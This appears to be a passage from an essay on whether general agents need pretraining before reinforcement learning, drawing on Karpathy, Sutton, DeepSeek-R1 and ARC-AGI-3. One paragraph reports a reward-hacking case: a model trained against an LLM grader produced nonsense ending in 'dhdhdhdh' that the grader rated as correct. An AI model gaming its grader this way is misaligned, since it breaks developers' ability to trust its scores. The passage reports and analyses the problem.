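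Agents can also learn many games together from their own play. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports that a single model for all the Atari 100k games scored 110.4% of the human level, compared with 114.2% for its baseline, the world-model method STORM. Such results depend on the network's design. According to *One Model for All Tasks* (2025), an earlier agent called UniZero played much worse when it trained on many games at once than when it trained on each alone. With a suitable design, joint training can keep learning one game from ruining play on another, at least when all the games are available throughout. Neither comparison measures how an agent would play a game outside the training set.

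DeepMind's AdA, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agent Team, 2023), is the strongest evidence that RL can produce agents that handle new tasks. AdA acts in a simulated three-dimensional world with a vast number of possible tasks, each with its own layout, objects, goal and rules. Under one such rule, a black cube and a yellow ball turn into a purple pyramid when they touch. The agent often cannot see the rules, so it has to discover them by trying things out.

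AdA gets several attempts at each task. The world resets between attempts, but AdA keeps its memory. During training, the team rewarded AdA across all the attempts, so using an early one to learn the rules could increase its overall reward. The team then froze its weights and gave it tasks it had never seen, including some designed by hand. AdA improved from one attempt to the next within minutes, at a speed comparable to that of human players.

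This is very close to the epistemic POMDP that Ghosh and colleagues described, with the task's rules as the hidden part. An agent without memory would repeat a failed experiment on every attempt. AdA keeps no explicit table of probabilities, but its memory has to serve the same purpose as a belief state. AdA is good evidence for the defenders' claim that partial observability is the right problem to work on, and for the critics' claim that the agent should learn its own way of representing what it doesn't know.

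AdA's test tasks were new only in how they combined familiar parts. The controls, the physics and the basic kinds of object and rule were the same as in training. AdA would have needed new training to play Atari games, because even the format of the actions is different.

### What more varied training can fix

AdA learned from reward, as DQN did. So if frozen agents in altered Atari games don't detect that their old habits no longer work, learning from reward doesn't make that failure inevitable. An agent that always plays the same game gains nothing by learning to test its assumptions, because they are always correct. AdA could test its assumptions because it had memory, and its tasks rewarded doing so.

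The shortcut in Pong also comes mainly from training on a single task. In the original game, an agent scores as well by watching the opponent's paddle as by watching the ball, so a training method that uses only the score has no basis for favoring the ball. If the opponent sometimes froze during training, an agent that relied on the opponent's paddle would lose points and learn not to.

Even when the training tasks stay the same, the choice of method affects how well an agent handles changes. In *From Observations to Events*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a world model to predict both what an image would look like and which parts of it would change. They built one version for Atari, EASimulus, and another for controlling simulated bodies, EADream. EADream trained against one background and was then tested with random colours or with videos playing behind the body. It did 45% better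 than DreamerV3, although neither had seen such changes before. A moving leg produces the same pattern of change whatever its colour, so what the model learns by predicting change stays useful when the colours are different. On Procgen's video games, the stabilised Q-learning method and PPO both trained on 200 levels of each game. On new levels, the Q-learning method averaged 0.40 on a normalised scale, against 0.33 for PPO. Better methods can therefore reduce how much variety an agent needs in training, though the improvement on Procgen was small.

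Forgetting is a fault of the method. Training on all tasks together hides it because the agent keeps practising each one, but a general agent will meet tasks one after another and cannot retrain on everything it has ever done. AdA doesn't solve this either. It can work out a new rule in minutes, but its weights stay frozen at test time, so what it learns is held only in memory and disappears when the task ends. It therefore cannot build up knowledge from one task to the next. Trouble with delayed actions is also a fault of the method, but a less serious one, because an agent that remembers its recent actions could in principle learn to allow for the delay.

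More variety in training tasks helps least when a new task differs from all of them in a way nobody anticipated. In 2021, DeepMind trained a predecessor of AdA on 3.4 million tasks in an earlier version of the same simulated world. The agent learned to build ramps and play hide and seek, and it could attempt nearly every new task the same generator produced. One hand-designed test put an object on the far side of a chasm. The agent could have built a ramp across, but it walked into the chasm and got stuck. None of its training worlds had contained a place it could not get out of, so its training had given it no reason to avoid one.

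## Whether representations must be learned before reward

A person playing the same game would probably have stopped at the edge of the chasm, because people already know about holes. A network trained to predict a large part of the internet may have learned about them too. Researchers disagree about whether such pretraining must come before learning from reward or leads away from general intelligence.

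### Karpathy's web agent

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, argued in October 2025 that representations must be learned first. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the episode *Andrej Karpathy*, that the years of RL on games, starting with Atari around 2013, were a misstep that OpenAI also made. Karpathy had doubted at the time that games would lead to general intelligence. He wanted an agent more like an accountant, so within OpenAI's Universe project he worked on one that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse.

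He now thinks this was far too early. The agent pressed keys and clicked more or less at random, and it earned rewards too rarely to learn from them. He thinks it lacked the power of representation that a language model gets from pretraining. He noted that people are training computer-using agents again, but this time they start from a language model.

Shi, Karpathy and colleagues introduced a platform for such agents in *World of Bits* (2017). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*, they concluded that standard supervised learning and RL gave adequate results on their tasks but left a large gap between agents and people. OpenAI later returned to the idea with ChatGPT agent. Casey Chu, who worked on it, said its computer-use part was codenamed "World of Bits 2".

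The order of events fits Karpathy's explanation, but networks also grew and computing became much cheaper between the two projects. The arithmetic of rare rewards is stronger evidence for his explanation than this history.

### Ten correct clicks

Web pages pose the same problem as Montezuma's Revenge, where random play almost never reaches the first reward. One simplified flight-booking task had about 100 page elements and over 14 million possible instructions, and an RL agent earned no reward in most attempts.

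Suppose a booking takes ten correct clicks in a row, each among 100 targets, and the agent earns a reward only at the end. An agent that clicks at random succeeds with probability (1/100)¹⁰, or once in 10²⁰ tries. At a billion tries a second, it would wait over 3,000 years on average for its first reward. An agent that gets each click right 80% of the time succeeds with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

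| Chance that each click is correct | Chance of ten in a row | Average tries per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10⁻²⁰ | 10²⁰ |
| 10% | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10 billion |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1,024 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 9.3 |
| 95% | 59.9% | 1.7 |

Pretraining only has to make the agent succeed at booking flights often enough for RL to start working. A network trained on millions of web pages will tend to expect a "Search" button after a choice of dates, and a few such expectations can greatly raise the chance of a correct click. RL can then improve the agent's accuracy further. Raising it from 80% to 95% per click makes a ten-click task more than five times as likely to succeed.

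The example depends on the agent getting no credit for partial progress. If the page signalled every correct click, and a wrong click did no harm, an agent could try the targets in turn and finish within 1,000 clicks. Designers sometimes add such signals, like the twelve milestones DreamerV3 was rewarded for on the way to a diamond, but they have to choose them for each task.

### How much reward can explain

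Richard Sutton and David Silver start from reward instead. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on RL, and Silver co-authored POMCP and later led DeepMind's work on Go. The central hypothesis of *Reward Is Enough*, their 2021 paper with Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, is that intelligence and its abilities "may be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward" (quoted by Alexander in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*). To earn rewards for a clean kitchen, a household robot has to recognise dishes, remember where they go, and ask about the ones it can't place. Perception, memory and language would all develop because they help it earn more reward.

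The hypothesis can be a claim about how to understand intelligence or about how to build it. AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview with Sutton, introduces it in the first form, but *Reward Is Enough* also calls its conjecture a direct pathway to constructing general intelligence. The paper argues that any ability the environment repeatedly demands must "ultimately" appear in the behaviour of a good enough agent. "Ultimately" sets no limit on the number of tries, and with no limit even an agent that clicks at random will book the flight. Karpathy's objection is about how many tries learning takes, so it can rule out the hypothesis as an engineering plan without refuting it as a theory of what intelligence is for.

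Alexander questions whether the list of abilities is complete. People can design RL agents, so a general AI should be able to as well, and he asks what environment would reward an agent for learning to do that. He takes no position. Language models now write RL code, but they learned to program largely from code written by people, so their success doesn't show that reward alone would have been enough. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) disputes a different assumption, that a single number can serve as the reward for every kind of intelligence.

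Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue on more practical grounds that a future agent should learn from a stream of its own experience that lasts for years. They say that imitation cannot take an agent far beyond what people already know, and that the best human data is running out. They acknowledge that RL agents mastered Atari, Go and StarCraft in simulators but never progressed to open-ended problems with many poorly defined rewards, and that human data gave language models a range of skills those agents lacked.

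An agent's rewards should also come from the consequences of its actions. If an expert rates a cake recipe only by reading it, the agent can never discover a good recipe that the expert underrates, but it can if somebody bakes the cake and reports how it tasted. Silver and Sutton suggest that, for a user who wants to get fitter, a neural network could combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward, and that the user's feedback could correct the network over time.

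Karpathy's experience suggests that this last part will be difficult. He described to Patel an experiment in which a language model graded another model's solutions to maths problems and the grade served as the reward. The scores suddenly became perfect because the solutions had turned into nonsense ending in "dhdhdhdh", which the grader rated as certainly correct. Developers could train the grader to reject that string, but a large network has endless other weaknesses that RL could exploit. Measured heart rates are harder to game than a grader's scores, but the network that weighs them against sleep and steps could still be exploited in the same way.

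The main example in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, using a program that checks proofs. This is impressive evidence for learning from reward, but the learning from people came first, which is the order Karpathy recommends.

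### Learning from more than reward

In September 2025, a month before Karpathy's interview, Sutton told Patel in *Richard Sutton* that temporal difference learning already deals with the problem of rare rewards. A chess player's long-term goal is to win, but a learned value function predicts the chance of winning throughout the game. When the player captures a piece, the prediction rises, and that rise immediately reinforces the move. The founder of a company that may take ten years to pay off can learn from progress in the same way.

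This works once the agent has some idea of what leads to success. An agent that has never finished a booking has had no reward to learn from, like DQN in Montezuma's Revenge before its first reward, so a correct first click doesn't raise its prediction of success.

Sutton's better reply is that reward is only a small part of what an agent learns from. His standard agent also has a world model, which learns from everything the agent senses, much as DreamerV3's does. An agent that has never booked a flight can still learn that clicking on a date field opens a calendar. Sutton would also reward an agent for understanding its environment better, which would give it a reason to click on things it had not tried.

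With this reply, Sutton comes closer to Karpathy than either of them suggests. Both expect most of an agent's knowledge to come from prediction, because reward carries too little information. But Karpathy starts with predicting text that people have written, while Sutton starts with predicting the results of the agent's own actions. An agent could follow Sutton's advice and still learn most of its representation before it received any reward.

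### Objections to starting with text

In the title of the interview, Patel says that Sutton thinks language models are a dead end. Sutton's main reason is that they learn what a person would say, not what will happen. A model of the world makes predictions that the agent can check. He argued that conversation has no goal and therefore no right thing to say, so a language model has nothing to check prior knowledge against and cannot hold such knowledge in any useful sense.

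Patel replied that RL gives language models a goal, such as solving Olympiad problems, and that the models had become very good at this. Sutton accepted the point for mathematics, where a system can compute the consequences of its assumptions. He thinks the physical world is different because an agent has to learn from experience what its actions do.

He seems to separate people's words from the world too sharply. Text includes repair manuals, laboratory records and bug reports, which describe the results of people's actions. A network that predicts them well has to capture some regularities of the world. It will miss many others, such as how much force it takes to open a particular jar, because nobody writes them down.

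Sutton is more convincing about what happens after training. If something surprises a language model in use, its weights don't change. The model can still adapt to text in its context, the transcript it is working from. Patel compared these two kinds of memory in his interview with Karpathy. A version of the language model Llama 3 with 70 billion weights was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), so its weights store about 0.07 bits per token. Its working memory grows by about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, about 35 million times as much. Karpathy therefore compares what a model learned in training to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. The detailed memory is lost when the transcript is gone, so a language model, like AdA, has difficulty building up knowledge from one task to the next.

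In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argues from the history of AI that methods built around human knowledge have repeatedly lost to general methods that can use more computation. He accepts that an agent could in principle start with human knowledge and then learn from experience, but he told Patel that in practice researchers have always become locked into the human knowledge. His favourite example is AlphaZero, which improved on its predecessor AlphaGo by learning entirely from games against itself.

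However, rewards are easier to find in self-play than on a web page. Every game of Go has a winner, so even two players who move at random produce a reward each time, and the opponent improves at the same pace as the agent. AlphaZero never faced odds of one in 10²⁰ of earning a reward by chance. Its success shows that human examples can be unnecessary when useful rewards are common from the start.

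Silver and Sutton also worry that agents will inherit people's mistakes. An agent that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and only experiments could have corrected it. Karpathy ran into the kind of fault Sutton would predict when he wrote nanochat, a small program for training a chatbot. He had replaced a standard component with his own code, and the coding models he used kept trying to put the standard component back because it is so common in the code they trained on. These were 2025 models, and models have improved quickly at coding since.

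Karpathy draws a different lesson from it. He thinks pretraining fills a network with facts and also builds the machinery to recognise patterns and solve problems. He would like to remove many of the facts and keep the machinery, which he calls the "cognitive core". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, agrees that researchers tried to build agents too soon, but doubts that knowledge gets in the way of thinking or that anyone could separate the two cleanly.

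Both sides also cite animals as evidence. Sutton points out that squirrels learn about the world without going to school, and that nobody shows a baby how to move its eyes. Karpathy replies that a newborn zebra can run within minutes because evolution has already provided much of that ability. He calls pretraining a "crappy evolution", a practical substitute for engineers who cannot rerun the real one. Patel objects that human DNA holds only about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution must mostly supply a way of learning, and Karpathy largely agrees. Even if we knew exactly how zebras develop, we still would not know which route to a capable machine takes fewer resources.

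### Sutton's position in 2026

In 2026, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning. Their interview in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* makes the disagreement look narrower. Sutton called language models "an amazing scientific breakthrough" and put the capable use of language at 20% or a quarter of intelligence. He repeated that prior knowledge and learning should work together. Javed accepts any amount of pretraining, as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. They still think today's language models are a dead end on the scaling reading of the term. But a quarter of intelligence would be a large contribution, so it is hard to attribute the contribution reading to Sutton.

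They propose two main changes to how networks learn. Each weight would get its own learning rate, which the network would also learn, so that a new example changed only the weights it needed to. A method called continual backprop would keep adding units with random weights, which the network could use for new learning. Sutton says these ideas make forgetting old skills "totally curable", but their company has yet to demonstrate this on a large model. Javed doesn't think developers could simply apply the methods to an existing language model. They would have to train a new one from scratch, so that it learned how to learn while it acquired its knowledge.

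Sutton also called it a big mistake to generate artificial training data when human data runs out. The critics' objection to hand-written models applies to simulators too, since any simulator that people write will be far simpler than the world. Javed added that people have to decide which artificial data is any good. His example was a drone that finds its way by echolocation. Engineers would have to work out the problem themselves before they could simulate the echoes, but a drone could learn from its own flights without waiting for them. When the interviewer Sonya Huang mentioned that newer self-driving companies had trained largely in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build and repair those simulators.

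MuZero learns a model and then plans with it, which contradicts Sutton's claim in the interview that nobody in the field had built such a system. He did allow that someone might find a counterexample. Javed's narrower claim, that no system plans with abstractions it has discovered for itself, is easier to defend. MuZero learns its own states but looks ahead one move at a time, so it has no single step like "take a plane to Edmonton".

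Javed also mentioned an exception to the complaint about frozen weights. The company behind the code editor Cursor regularly updates its autocomplete model with data from its many users. He considers this continual learning, but inefficient, because one person cannot teach the model something that applies only to their own work.

### What RL adds to a pretrained model

If pretraining supplies the representations, RL might teach a model new skills or only make it use its existing ones more reliably. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually clear test in *DeepSeek-R1*. The company trained a pretrained language model by RL on problems with checkable answers, without first showing it any worked solutions. The model's accuracy on single attempts at AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

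The method compares several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt gets a score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

where rᵢ is its reward. Training makes every token in an attempt more likely if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the model tries a problem 16 times and four answers are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so right attempts score +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. At 11% per try, a group of 16 flight bookings would contain at least one success 84% of the time. For the agent that clicks at random, practically every group would be empty.

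Karpathy considers this kind of learning wasteful even when it works, and he described it to Patel as "sucking supervision through a straw". A successful attempt may include several wrong steps, and the model learns to repeat those too. A person would review the solution and work out which parts had helped. Karpathy still regards RL as an advance on imitation because it can find solutions that no person has written down.

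DeepSeek's researchers also compared two ways of improving a smaller model with 32 billion weights. It scored 47.0% on AIME after RL training and 72.6% after training to imitate solutions produced by the full DeepSeek-R1. The smaller model therefore improved more by imitating good examples than by its own trial and error, although DeepSeek-R1 had itself improved through RL.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared RL-trained models with their base models using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The RL-trained models did better when k was 1, but the base models caught up and overtook them when k was large, often in the hundreds. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had mostly made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, and had narrowed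 the range of problems they could solve at all.

A made-up case with two problems shows how both results can hold:

| | Original model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 1% | 0% |
| Average with one attempt | 5.5% | 45% |
| Average with 256 attempts | 96% | 50% |

RL has made the model eight times as good at a single attempt, and has also destroyed its rare ability to solve problem B.

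What this implies for general intelligence depends on how many attempts an agent may make before we say it can do a task. If we allow 10²⁰, even random clicking can book a flight. An agent in the world often gets one try, and many tasks have no answer key for picking the best of 256 attempts, so making rare successes dependable may be most of what a user needs. On the scientific question of where abilities come from, Yue and colleagues still have good evidence that the RL methods they tested relied heavily on what pretraining had supplied.

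The strongest contrary results come from longer training and from more controlled tasks. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia trained a small model by RL for over 2,000 steps on a wide mixture of problems. The trained model could solve some kinds of problem that the starting model failed regardless of how many attempts it made, and it improved most where the starting model had been weakest. But the starting model had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the study did not compare RL with pretraining alone.

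Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) had more control over what their model knew. For *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, they invented functions that transform strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, so the model could not have met them in pretraining. They first taught the model each function separately. After RL on combinations of two functions, the model could apply longer combinations than any it had trained on. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems did not produce this ability. The ability is a new skill, because the model learned a general way of combining functions. But it also built on the individual functions the model had learned before RL, as one would expect from Karpathy's view.

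### Unfamiliar games and everyday software

Success on maths problems is weak evidence that an agent can cope with an environment it has never seen. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests this with small games that come without instructions. The agent has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning, much as AdA had to discover the rules of its tasks. People can solve all the games. The score depends on how many games the agent solves and how many actions it needs compared with people.

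At the release in March, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%, as rescored in April. Language models had already had enormous amounts of pretraining and a good deal of RL, but neither had prepared them for these games. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, so the low scores in March were not proof that pretrained models could not learn to explore.

On the same day, ARC Prize reported a second score for Astra, 99.9%. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes observations to the model, carries out its chosen actions and manages the record of what has happened. The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, which treats every company's model alike and so gives the fairer comparison between models. For the 99.9%, ARC Prize used a harness with features that OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context. Changing the harness can therefore raise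 a model's score by 37 percentage points. Much of the harness's job is to determine what the agent remembers, as a belief state does in a POMDP planner.

Computer-using agents have also improved greatly since Universe. OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark, has 369 tasks in ordinary software, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. People completed about 72% of them, and the best model at the time completed about 12%. OpenAI reported 38% for its computer-using agent in January 2025, and Anthropic reported 73% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, on a revised version of the test. These tasks are much closer to Karpathy's accountant than Atari games are, but they are a weaker test of how agents handle unfamiliar situations, because the internet is full of instructions for using spreadsheets.

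DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, uses the company's pretrained Gemini language model to play video games. It sees only the screen and acts through a virtual keyboard and mouse. DeepMind reported that it roughly doubled the success rate of the first SIMA and could follow instructions in games outside its training, including the Viking survival game ASKA. It first learned from recordings of people playing, then practised by itself in new games, with Gemini proposing tasks and estimating how well it did. DeepMind acknowledged that the agent still struggled with long tasks and had a short memory. SIMA 2 is still a clear advance in transfer over Gato, which needed further demonstrations to take on a new task.

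All these agents start from a pretrained model, as Karpathy said they would have to. But none of the comparisons shows how much of the gain came from pretraining. Developers typically change the network size, pretraining data, RL and harness together between releases, and they publish few details about any of them. GPT-6 Astra may have been trained on games that resemble those in ARC-AGI-3. Sutton made a similar complaint to Patel, calling language models a poor way to do science because nobody outside the companies knows what they were trained on.

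Separating the causes would require comparing agents with the same network design, harness and total computation. One could start from random weights, another from pretraining on text, and a third from pretraining on its own unrewarded exploration. All three would then get the same RL training in environments they had never seen. Based on the rare-reward arithmetic, the agent starting from random weights would probably learn almost nothing on long tasks. Karpathy and Sutton disagree about the other two, and nearly all the agents released so far have been pretrained on text.
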